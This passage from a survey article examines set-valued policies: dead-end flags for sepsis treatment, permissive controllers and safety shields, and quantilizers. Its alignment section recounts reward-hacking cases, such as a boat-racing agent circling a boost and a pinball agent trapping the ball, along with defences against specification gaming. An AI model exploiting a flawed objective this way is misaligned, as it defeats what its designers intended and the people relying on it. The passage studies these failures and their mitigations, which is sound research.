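The researchers first tested the theory on LifeGate, a small grid where an agent tries to reach a "life gate" and avoid "death gates". The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it observes only its own position. In one area, the dead-end, its actions have no effect. At each step there, it drifts towards a death gate with a probability of 70% and otherwise stays where it is, so it may survive for many steps after death has become inevitable.

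Ordinary Q-learning, stopped a little early, gave most of the dead-end area values close to −1 in the first problem and close to 0 in the second. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated this area from most of the grid, with a few errors where learning was incomplete. But the agent could try every move in every square many times, which isn't possible with hospital records.

For sepsis, Fatemi and colleagues trained three neural networks on past records:

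1. The state-construction network reads a patient's 44 measurements and previous doses in four-hour steps, and learns to predict the next measurements. Its summary of the patient's history, a list of 64 numbers, serves as the state.
2. The D-network estimates Q_D for each of the 25 doses in that state.
3. The R-network estimates Q_R for the same doses.

The program puts a red flag on a dose if Q_D is at or below −0.25 and Q_R is at or below 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. The program checks whether the patient's state is a possible dead-end by comparing the median Q_D and Q_R over the 25 doses with the same thresholds.

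These flags are much weaker than the definition of a dead-end. Taken literally, an estimate of −0.25 means that the best later care would save 75% of patients. Using the median weakens the flags further, because it crosses the threshold once the estimates for 13 of the 25 doses do, even if the other 12 doses are safe. The researchers used the median instead of the maximum because the highest of 25 estimates is often an error about a dose that doctors rarely gave.

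The estimates are also hard to read as probabilities. Each batch of 64 recorded training steps included two from a store of patients' last steps before death. If stays averaged fourteen steps, as the AI Clinician's did, this raised the share of deaths in the batches more than fivefold, which would make treatments look more dangerous. Deep Q-learning tends to overestimate values, which would make them look safer.

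A fixed threshold also doesn't measure how much worse a dose is than the best one. If one dose gives a 95% chance of recovery and another gives 80%, neither crosses the red threshold, so the program treats a loss of 15 percentage points as acceptable. If the best dose for a very ill patient gives a 60% chance, the program flags every dose, including the best. A near-equality set would exclude the 80% dose in the first case and keep the best dose in the second, but it requires estimating which dose is best, which Fatemi and colleagues were trying to avoid.

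They argue that identifying dead-ends is an exponentially smaller problem than finding the best policy. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, restates this as a claim that the method "provably requires exponentially less data". The paper's argument applies to a table of values that all start at −1. With that starting point, only the values of treatments certain to lead to a dead-end need to be exact, but every untried treatment also looks like a dead-end. The argument does not carry over directly to the neural networks in the sepsis study.

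### The 12% of treatments

The sepsis study used data from 19,611 patients in MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation. The results come from a test group of 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. The table shows the share of patients with a red flag at various times before the end of their records.

| Hours before the end | Dose given: died | Dose given: survived | State: died | State: survived |
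|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The paper's best-known result, that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, comes from the 12.2% in the second row. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 246 patients who died and had records going back that far, so the figure represents about 30 people at a single point in their care.

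A flag means that the estimated risk after the treatment was high. This may be because the patient was already very ill, so a flag also doesn't show that the treatment did harm. To show that, the researchers would need to compare the treatment with an alternative. The state columns allow a rough comparison because they apply the same thresholds to the median dose. At 24 hours, the program flagged the doctors' dose slightly more often than the median dose. From 12 hours onwards, it flagged the doctors' dose less often.

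Fatemi and colleagues also report that, around the time of a patient's first flag, the dose given had a clearly lower estimated value than the fifth-best of the 25 doses. But even if all 25 were equally good and the estimates differed only by chance, a dose picked at random would rank below the fifth-best 80% of the time.

Microsoft says more cautiously that these treatments "could be detrimental", but also suggests that the approach might save tens of thousands of lives, given that more than 200,000 Americans die of sepsis each year. Twelve percent of 200,000 is 24,000, but preventing that many deaths would require every flagged treatment to have caused the patient's death and a better treatment to have been available.

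### The warning of four to eight hours

The paper's introduction reports that the method detects deterioration four to eight hours before doctors intervene. This result comes from 151 test patients who had at least 24 hours of records before their first red or yellow flag and 16 hours after it. Of these, 77 survived and 74 died.

On average, the program's estimates of their values began to fall sharply four to eight hours before its first flag. This interval therefore doesn't measure how long before death the flag appeared. The researchers note that the fall coincided with a steep increase in fluids and vasopressors. Doctors had apparently noticed by then that something was wrong, and a doctor who relied on the flag would have learned of it later.

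The flags also miss most patients who die. Even four hours before death, 78% of them were not in a red-flagged state. Long-lasting flags are more informative, since about a third of the patients who died had a red flag for eight hours or more, compared with 0.5% of those who survived.

Looser thresholds flag more of the patients who died, but also many more who survived. At 48 hours, the red flag identifies about five patients who died and at most six who survived. The yellow flag adds about 18 who died and perhaps 40 who survived. Fatemi and colleagues reply that hospitals can adjust the thresholds, and that with looser settings the estimated values for survivors and non-survivors also separate after the first flag. But they chose the original thresholds from histograms of the test patients' values, so the error rates in the table are probably too low.

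### Are the treatments to blame?

Confounding by severity is a risk here, as it is for the dose sets learned from the same database. The program could attribute deaths to a high dose when the illness caused them, and a false warning could then keep patients from getting a treatment they need.

Fatemi and colleagues argue that patients who died were not inherently different from those who lived. In the group of 151, survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values and organ-failure scores before the first flag, and diverged only afterwards. But the researchers had selected patients who went at least 24 hours without a flag, which partly guarantees that their estimated values were similar. The comparison also can't reveal differences that were never recorded. The paper leaves for future work the causal relationship between treatments and outcomes, tests at another hospital, and a review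 of the warnings by doctors.

Records also can't prove that a patient was in a dead-end, because that is a claim about every possible treatment and the records show only the one the patient received. The researchers cite doctors' and nurses' notes as confirmation, including discussions of moving a patient to comfort care. These notes show that staff or relatives had lost hope, but they don't prove that no treatment could have worked.

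Even a correct label would apply only to the treatments in the model. One patient whose notes appear in the paper had an abdominal wall infection that had probably killed some tissue. Surgeons can remove dead tissue, but surgery isn't among the model's 25 options. A patient who would die on any combination of fluids and vasopressors might still survive with a different kind of treatment.

### When a warning becomes a reason to stop

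If doctors believe that a patient is in a dead-end, they may stop treatment, and the patient's death will then seem to confirm the label. The training data may already contain such cases, because the paper's definition of death includes stays that ended when staff disconnected life support or a patient asked for treatment to stop. A program trained on these records can learn that certain states lead to death when they actually led to a decision to stop treatment.

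The table shows how serious it could be to mistake a red-flagged state for a dead-end. At 48 hours, up to about half of the patients in red-flagged states survived, but none would have if the states had been true dead-ends.

Fatemi and colleagues anticipated this danger and write that nobody should use the method alone to exclude patients from treatment. They say a red flag is not a mathematical dead-end, and they intend the flags to narrow the doctor's options and draw urgent attention to patients who can still be saved. Microsoft adds that the method is not for clinical use, and that nobody has studied how its warnings would affect doctors or patients.

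The label "dead-end" conflicts with the instructions to give these patients urgent attention, because no treatment could help a patient who had truly reached one. The researchers consider the states just before a dead-end the most important to flag, since these may offer the last chance to act. A label such as "high risk" would describe what the thresholds measure and give doctors less reason to give up.

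### Earlier warnings from worst-case estimates

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces the average outcome with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of possible outcomes. Suppose α is 0.1 and a treatment leads to death in 4 of 100 cases. The worst ten outcomes are four deaths and six recoveries, so their average in the first problem is −0.4, compared with −0.04 over all 100 cases. If at least ten of the 100 patients die, the average of the worst ten is −1.

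Because the only outcomes are −1 and 0, exact values would follow a simple formula, where p is the minimum probability of death:

CVaR = −min(1, p/α)

In theory, then, the new measure adds no information beyond p. It stretches the scale for small risks and gives all risks above α the same value. It also makes the security rule stricter. With α = 0.1, a treatment with a 10% minimum risk of death gets a cap of 0, so the caps rule out every option for a patient whose treatments all carry at least that risk.

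This helps explain why, in LifeGate, the new method raised the alarm three steps earlier on average than the original. Its threshold was −0.5, and the original method's was −0.15. With exact values, the new method would therefore raise the alarm at a 5% risk of death and the original at 15%.

They then applied it to 6,188 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital, of whom 836 died. On average, it raised its first flag about ten hours before the original method did. The results were very similar for patients who survived, so both true and false alarms came earlier.

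Comparing the methods across all thresholds is fairer. Killian and colleagues did this with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a method that perfectly separates patients who died from those who survived.

| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 |
| With a penalty on high value estimates | 0.77 |
| With worst-case estimates | 0.77 |
| With both | 0.79 |

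The penalty comes from conservative Q-learning and counteracts overestimates for treatments that are rare in the data. It accounts for most of the improvement on its own. Since exact worst-case values would rank patients no better than the risks themselves, the improvement in the third row probably also comes from more accurate estimates. The overall 20% increase in detection reported in the abstract is the relative rise from 0.66 to 0.79, not the share of additional patients detected.

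Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments and repeat the warning against using the method to withhold care. Their test group contained 167 patients who died, all from one hospital.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also study dead-ends, but outside medicine. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, they train one policy solely to avoid harm and use it to judge which states are still safe. They argue that judging safety by the policy that performs the task is too cautious, because it can rule out states from which a safer policy could still avoid harm.

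Yan and colleagues' 2025 sepsis policy also steers away from some treatments, but its "guardian" penalises combinations of patient and dose that are unlike those in the records. The guardian could miss a dose that killed many patients if doctors gave it often, but dead-end discovery is meant to flag such a dose. Dead-end discovery might fail to flag a rarely used dose because the networks overestimated its value, an error the guardian is meant to prevent.

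## Controllers and robots: computing every action that keeps a safety guarantee

Dead-end discovery estimates danger from hospital records, but engineers who design controllers, the programs that operate machines, often have a model of how the machine can behave. They state a safety requirement, use the model to calculate which actions could break it, and forbid as few actions as they can while still meeting the requirement. The remaining actions form a set-valued policy, which this field usually calls a permissive strategy.

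### A water tank that must not overflow

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

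Opening the valve can add 6 litres before the controller can close it again. The controller may therefore open it at 93 litres but not at 94, because the level could then reach 100. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres, so the controller may close it only at 4 litres or above. From 4 to 93 litres, both choices are safe.

To find such limits in general, engineers treat the problem as a game against the environment, in which the inflow and outflow are always the most harmful possible. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The program starts with every state in which nothing has gone wrong. It then removes each state from which the environment could force the system out of the remaining states, whatever the controller does, and repeats this until no more can be removed. The controller may take any action that is certain to lead to one of the remaining states. The removed states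 resemble dead-ends, but failure from them is not certain because the real environment may be less harmful than the worst case.

### When a largest set exists

In *Permissive strategies* (2002), Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz proved that this procedure gives the most permissive safe strategy. Any action it forbids could lead to a state where the environment can force a failure, so no safe strategy can include that action. Each permitted action leads to a state that still has a safe action, so combining two safe strategies gives another safe strategy. The near-equal treatments in the depression work can't always be combined this way.

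Other goals may have no most permissive strategy. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a parcel but may first drive laps of a corridor. A strategy that allows a limited number of laps before delivery meets the goal, but a more permissive strategy could always allow one more. A strategy without a limit would let the robot drive laps forever and never deliver the parcel. Bernet and colleagues proved that any game with a most permissive winning strategy is essentially a safety game.

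For other games, they count visits to undesirable states and treat exceeding a limit as a failure. This turns the problem into a safety game, though possibly an exponentially larger one. A delivery deadline would likewise turn the robot's task into a safety game.

They wanted permissive strategies for two practical reasons. If a temporary fault makes one action unavailable, the controller can take another instead of waiting. Engineers can also add requirements later, which is harder if the first design has already ruled out the behaviour they need.

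### A limit on the probability of failure

Many machines cannot be perfectly safe, because sensors fail and wheels slip. Engineers then set a limit on the probability of failure, but a single largest set of allowed actions is no longer guaranteed to exist. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, illustrate this with a limit of 0.3 and one unsafe combination of actions, which fails with probability 0.36. The following example uses the same two probabilities, but its other numbers are invented.

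A robot has three states: the start, a narrow passage and a collision. At the start, action a leads into the passage with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.4. In the passage, action c causes a collision with probability 0.6 and action d with probability 0.4. If the robot avoids the passage or gets through it without a collision, it reaches its goal and the run ends.

| At the start | In the passage | Probability of collision |
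|---|---|---|
| a | c | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| a | d | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| b | c | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| b | d | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

Actions a and c each appear in a safe plan, but the controller cannot permit both. It can permit either a and b at the start and only d in the passage, or only b at the start and both c and d in the passage, and neither of these sets contains the other.

The controller can avoid this by remembering its earlier actions. After a, the robot enters the passage with probability 0.6, so the collision risk there can be at most 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which permits only d. After b, it enters with probability 0.4, so the risk can be up to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which permits both c and d. A controller that keeps track of this limit can permit all three safe plans.

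Listing every forbidden combination is impractical for larger problems. Junges and colleagues describe a chain of n states in which the number of smallest forbidden combinations grows exponentially with n, reaching at least 184,756 for 20 states.

### Choosing which actions to block

If several sets meet the guarantee, the designer needs a way to compare them. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) uses the average number, or weight, of the moves a strategy blocks. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015; first presented in 2014) extends this idea to systems with both chance events and a hostile environment.

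A multi-strategy is a set-valued policy, meaning it returns a set of permitted actions in each state. It is "sound" if the requirement holds whichever permitted actions the controller takes and whatever the environment does. The designer assigns a penalty for blocking each action, and the program looks for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. A static penalty adds up the penalties for blocked actions over all states. A dynamic penalty is the expected total during a run, so blocking an action in a rarely visited state adds little to it.

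In their example, a robot must cross four locations in at most five moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. A single-action policy that minimises moves follows only the first route. The best multi-strategy permits both routes and blocks only one action, a move north.

For static penalties, they use an integer program that closely resembles Milani Fard and Pineau's, which Dräger and colleagues do not cite. Each action again has a switch, y(s,a), equal to 1 if the policy permits it, and the permitted actions again limit each state's worst-case value, x(s). The objective and the guarantee are different:

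minimise Σ ψ(s,a)(1 − y(s,a))

x(start) ≥ b

Here ψ(s,a) is the penalty for blocking action a in state s, and b is the required minimum reward. The policy cannot block the environment's actions. The guarantee applies only from the starting state, whereas Milani Fard and Pineau's applies from every state. The policy can therefore permit risky actions in states that the system rarely reaches, as long as the expected total reward from the starting state is at least b.

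Without discounting, the program also needs extra conditions for loops. If a permitted action leads back to the same state without reward, the limit on that state's value reduces to x(s) ≤ x(s), which is true of any number. The extra conditions stop the program from assigning a positive value to a state where the system could loop forever and earn nothing.

Dräger and colleagues proved that their problem is NP-hard, as Milani Fard and Pineau had suspected of theirs. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Blocking an action is like packing an item because it adds a penalty (the weight) and may raise the guaranteed reward (the value).

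They nevertheless solved models with up to about 100,000 states. The table gives the times for the solver that was faster overall of the two they used. Penalties can't be compared between systems because each system has its own weights.

| System | Requirement | States | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Services reach preferred machines with probability at least 0.9999 | 8,841 | 0.001 | 1.5 s |
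| Household energy scheme | A user deviates from the rules with probability at most 0.1 | 62,245 | 52 | 19.4 s |
| Household energy scheme | The same, at most 0.01 | 62,245 | 186 | 12.3 s |
| Investor | At least 90% of the highest guaranteed expected profit | 21,593 | 1 | 209 s |
| Team formation | One task succeeds with probability at least 0.9999 | 96,666 | 0.89 | 3.8 s |

In the energy scheme, the stricter limit more than triples the penalty. If the investor gives up 10% of the profit, the policy blocks only one action. The investor must buy shares immediately but can then choose freely, even in an adversarial market. Finding a single-action policy for the same model took 2.2 seconds, about a hundredth of the time needed to find this one.

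A *randomised* multi-strategy chooses the set of permitted actions at random. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 0, and the expected reward must be at least 0.5. A fixed set must always block the second action. A randomised multi-strategy can permit both actions on half the visits and only the first on the others. In a sensor-network model, randomising reduced the penalty from 2 to 0.38. This may suit a machine, but a doctor or pilot would struggle with options that change at random.

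### Learning inside the set

A robot may know where it can safely go before it knows how much energy each route uses. Junges and colleagues' method lets it learn the costs without taking unsafe risks:

1. A solver finds a set-valued policy that keeps the worst-case probability of failure within the limit, and adds actions until no more will fit.
2. The robot explores with Q-learning, taking only permitted actions, and finds the cheapest policy within the set.
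3. The program calculates a lower bound on the cost of any policy, safe or unsafe. For actions that the robot has not tried, it assumes the lowest possible cost.
4. If the robot's policy is cheap enough, or matches the lower bound, the search ends. Otherwise, the program excludes that policy and looks for another set.

In one test, a robot had to cross a five-by-five grid with at most a 10% chance of meeting a janitor who moved at random. The first set already contained the safe policy with the lowest fuel use, 88.6, but computing the set took 813 seconds for only 625 states.

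The method did less well with an explorer that had to stay in radio contact. The best policy in the first set had a cost of 163.1, more than twice the optimum of 72.9, and after seven sets the lowest cost was still 78.2. A set can therefore exclude the best safe policy even when no action can be added to it without losing the safety guarantee. In the example with the passage, the set that permits a and b at the start excludes the plan b then c, which might use the least energy.

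Junges and colleagues also found that counting permitted actions can favor the wrong policies, because a solver can raise the count by steering the robot away from most of the grid and permitting every action in the states it never reaches. They suggest counting only actions in reachable states, and this correction would also apply to Milani Fard and Pineau's measure of size.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a "shield", a separate program that stops a learner from taking unsafe actions. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each decision, and so acts as a set-valued policy. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It also works with a finished policy that wasn't designed for one.

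The simplest post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the learner rank several actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. They also consider whether to punish the learner for an unsafe choice or give it the reward earned by the replacement. In both cases the shield must stay on after training, because the learned policy may still choose unsafe actions.

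### Shields built from data

Writing a model by hand takes expertise, so *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one automatically from a simulated grid world. Before training, the program calculates the minimum risk after each action, the quantity that dead-end discovery estimates from records. The user then chooses the risk threshold above which the shield blocks an action. In a game with an opponent, the calculation assumes a worst-case opponent, so the agent can learn its task without first learning by trial and error how to escape.

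A threshold on each action does not by itself limit the total risk, because small risks add up over a run, just as small losses of value do over a long treatment. The shield also needs an exact copy of the simulator's rules, which is not available for a real machine.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model from samples. It warns that a shield built on the most likely transition probabilities has no guarantee and can be unsafe, so its method plans for the worst case within a range of probabilities that very probably contains the true ones.

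In the example with the passage, suppose engineers know the other probabilities but have estimated action d's collision risk of 0.4 from 50 trials. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.54, so the risk of taking a and then d could be as high as 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.32, and a cautious shield would reject that plan. With 500 trials, the upper end falls to 0.44 and the plan's risk to 0.27, so the shield would permit it. More data enlarges the set of actions a shield permits, whereas it shrinks a set of treatments that might be best.

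The method also requires the user to know which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability a possible transition can have. Otherwise, no number of trials can rule out a rare accident that has not happened yet. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, the chance of missing a given one in 500 trials is at most 0.7%.

*ProSh* (2025) does not need a model of the environment. It adds a risk allowance to the state, as in the example of the robot with a memory, and uses a learned "backup critic" to estimate how safe the system can still be. The guarantee depends on this critic's accuracy, which is a particular concern early in training. The theoretical results also focus on environments without chance events, where the risk allowance does not have to be divided between possible next states.

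Continuous systems raise another difficulty, because a program cannot check infinitely many positions and speeds one by one. Alshiekh and colleagues handle this with a coarse model that has finitely many states. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) looks for a region in which a controller can very probably keep the system. Its method applies to models whose transition probabilities depend linearly on known features, which can describe infinitely many states. It uses one batch of data to propose a larger region and a separate batch to certify it, so that a region suggested by chance is not confirmed by the same data. The resulting shield works with any learning algorithm, but its guarantee depends on the linear model being right.

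### If the model is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof about a model does not apply to a machine that behaves differently. If the tank's valve could let in 3 litres per second, the shield would still permit opening it at 93 litres, which could raise the level to 102. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield does not have to prevent failures after the environment departs from the model, and once it detects a departure, it permits every action from then on. An engineer could instead use that detection to shut the system down.

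One reply is that the model can be rough as long as its assumptions are cautious. The tank's shield needs only upper and lower limits on the flows, not their probabilities or a model of how the heater works. If engineers doubt the valve's limit of 2 litres per second, they can assume 3. The controller could then open the valve only at 90 litres or below, which reduces its choices slightly. But if they made every assumption this cautious, there might be no safe action left.

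The other option is to learn the limits from data, as in robust shielding. This suits a robot that engineers can test repeatedly under controlled conditions. It would work less well for sepsis, because more hospital records would not remove the confounding. The largest effect a dose can have is also unknown, whereas engineers know the largest flow through a valve.

Even with a correct model, the guarantee covers only the failures that the designer listed. The tank's specification doesn't mention water temperature, so a controller could satisfy it and still scald someone. The guarantee also doesn't require actions to be useful, so a robot that never moves may satisfy it. By contrast, every treatment in a near-equality set should work almost as well as the best one.

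### When the goal or the operator changes

A safety set has the advantage of not depending on the controller's goal. If electricity prices change, the tank's controller can learn a new way to save money while the shield stays the same. A company that had verified only one action for each state would have to verify the new policy from the beginning. Near-equal treatments lack this advantage because a new reward changes which treatments are nearly equal. The investor's set also lacks it because what it guarantees is a share of the profit.

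The guarantee also holds for any person or learning program that stays within the set, even if one later replaces another. In Dräger and colleagues' model of a stock-monitoring app, the policy always permits at least two data sources, so the app can continue if one fails. This is a reason not to fix a single action when engineers verify the system, but it doesn't rule out single-action policies in general, since a learning program inside a shield may well end up with one.

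When the requirement allows some probability of failure, successive operators must also use the same safe set. Similarly, a doctor treating depression cannot safely switch between margins during treatment. In the passage example, if one operator took action a under one safe set and the next took action c under the other, the two actions together would exceed the limit. This cannot happen with the water tank, because every safe policy belongs to the same largest set.

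## Imperfect objectives: agents that do not take the top-scoring action

A shield or permissive controller prevents only the failures that its designer listed. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, also worry about unlisted failures. Maximising a slightly wrong objective can lead directly to such failures, because an action may score highly as a result of the mistake. Some of these researchers have therefore designed agents that don't always take the top-scoring action.

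### When the highest score comes from an error

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples of agents that scored well without doing what their designers intended. A program trained to score points in the boat-racing game Coastrunners drove in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over. In both cases, the reward measured ordinary behaviour reasonably well but measured the highest-scoring behaviour badly.

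Random error has a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 actions all have a true value of 50, and the program's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The top-scoring action will typically score about 66, which is 16 points above its true value entirely because of error.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the regressional form, choosing the highest score also selects for random errors. In the extremal form, the measure breaks down at extreme values. In the causal form, an agent acts on something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial form, other agents manipulate the measure. A remedy for one form may not work for the others.

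Choosing among near-equal actions assumes the scores are correct, so it doesn't protect against a wrong objective. The set of near-equal actions always contains the top-scoring action and may contain nothing else. If driving in circles in a racing game scores 1,000 points and properly racing scores at most 800, a 5% margin allows driving in circles but not racing. More data wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimates of the wrong objective more precise.

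The methods in this section also differ from set-valued policies in that the program still executes one action itself. They change how the program selects that action.

### Drawing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, D, which gives the probability of each action under behaviour the designer considers reasonably safe. For example, D could reflect how likely a person is to take each action.

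The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution. It then draws one of them at random:

Q(a) = D(a)/q if action a is in the top fraction q

Q(a) = 0 otherwise

An action that falls across the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. With q = 1, the program imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it takes the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under the base distribution.

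No action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If c(a) is the harm from action a that the score omits, and this harm is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

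Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and the highest-scoring one is catastrophic. An agent that samples from the base distribution takes it 0.1% of the time, and a maximiser takes it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top 100 actions, so it takes the catastrophic one 1% of the time. This is ten times the base rate, which equals the bound.

The table adds two assumptions: the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 points that the score omits. Points are rounded to whole numbers.

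| Rule | Chance of catastrophe | Average score | Expected hidden loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 0.1% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.2% | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| q = 0.1 | 1% | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| q = 0.01 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best q here is about 0.14, but finding it requires knowing how many points the catastrophe subtracts. If it subtracted 100,000 points, no quantilizer would do better than imitation, and even imitation would lose more than it gained.

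### What the guarantee requires

Taylor proved that no other rule achieves a higher average score with the same protection. A designer who doesn't know which actions are harmful has to allow for the worst case, in which all the harm comes from the action whose probability the program has raised by the largest factor. To limit the expected harm to ten times the base level, the program must therefore cap every action at ten times its base probability. Within those caps, it gets the highest average score by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the top-scoring one, until the probabilities add up to 100%, which makes it a quantilizer.

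The proof assumes that the score leaves out harms but no benefits. Carey examined what happens without this assumption. He divides an action's real performance into the score and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over the demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, then

expected performance ≥ average score − k/q

In the example, k is 1, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is guaranteed at least 95 − 10 = 85 points. If actions can also have hidden benefits of up to c points, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With c = 5, it falls by 45 points to 40, which is below the 49 that imitation still guarantees.

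The guarantee falls this far because hidden benefits in ordinary actions can mask hidden harm in the top-scoring ones. If the lower 90% of actions each had a hidden benefit of 5 points, the top 10% could have an average hidden loss of 55 points and the overall average would still be −1. When hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. When harms are limited but benefits are not, Carey shows that either imitating or maximising gives the best guarantee, not a quantilizer in between.

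Carey also tested quantilizers in three games, giving them a reward that differed from the real aim. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human playthroughs.

| Game | Reward given | What the maximiser did | Recorded games | Quantilizers against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish | 901 | Somewhat worse |
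| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. But plain imitation did even better in two, so the benefit there came from not maximising, and selecting the top-scoring playthroughs added nothing. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, because trapping the ball could only count against the program.

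Carey points out that the quantilizers were given only samples from the base distribution and imitated them imperfectly. The samples were also small. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little data for learning to play.

### Where a safe base distribution comes from

How much protection the bound gives depends on the base distribution, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on how the designer specifies it. Records of human behaviour are the obvious source, but people make mistakes. If doctors give a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might give it once in 100. The bound limits how much worse than people the program can be, which is reassuring only where human error is rare or does little harm.

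A program must also estimate the base distribution from examples. If people never take an action but the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the guarantee allows the quantilizer to take it 1% of the time. Rare actions are the hardest to estimate, and they may include the most harmful ones.

A designer who uses quantilization doesn't have to check each action. *Embedded Agency* notes that the method makes it possible to trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it. Listing every dangerous action may be impossible, but it may be fairly easy to say that people in a certain job rarely cause disasters. Quantilization also gives no probability to harmful plans that the people whose behavior defines the base distribution would never attempt.

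*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes another way to use human behaviour as a safeguard. It analyses an agent that usually maximises a pessimistic estimate of its reward but sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar situations where it can't rule out low ones. If the mentors are safe, the agent avoids actions that they would avoid. The method still requires safe mentors, and the agent is a variant of AIXI, which is a mathematical ideal rather than a practical program.

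### How the bound weakens over many steps

A quantilizer that samples a new action at every step can be much less safe than the bound suggests. Suppose a disaster requires nine particular actions in a row, each of which has a base probability of 10% and the highest score at its step. An agent sampling from the base distribution would take all nine about once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause the disaster every time, because it would always choose the highest-scoring 10% at each step.

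Over T steps, the probability of a sequence can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)^T. The importance weights in the sepsis evaluations also multiply across steps. A quantilizer based on doctors' recorded doses would limit each step's weight to 10, but over fourteen steps the product could still reach 10^14.

If each step causes its own separate harm, and earlier choices don't make later steps more dangerous, the total expected harm is at most ten times the base level. This limit can fail when harm builds up through a combination of steps.

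The program can avoid the multiplication by ranking complete plans and drawing only once. The nine-step disaster would then have a probability of at most ten in a billion. But the number of plans grows exponentially with their length, so the program would have to rank only a sample of them. It would also have to keep following its chosen plan even after learning something new, unless the plan specified in advance how to respond.

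*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that picks one state at random from all those with an observed reward above some threshold. It does this because the observed reward may be false in a few states. If 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and at most ten of them are corrupt, their average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that maximises observed reward might settle in a corrupt state, where the true reward could be 0.

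Choosing an action by a single random draw limits performance as well as harm. If people would think of a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it at most once in 100,000. The quantilizer can do about as well as the best tenth of what people already do, which may be enough for routine work but not for a problem that nobody has solved.

### Tests with language models and robots

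Recent experiments mostly use a simpler method called best-of-N. A program generates N candidate answers or movements, a separate reward model scores them, and the program uses the one with the highest score.

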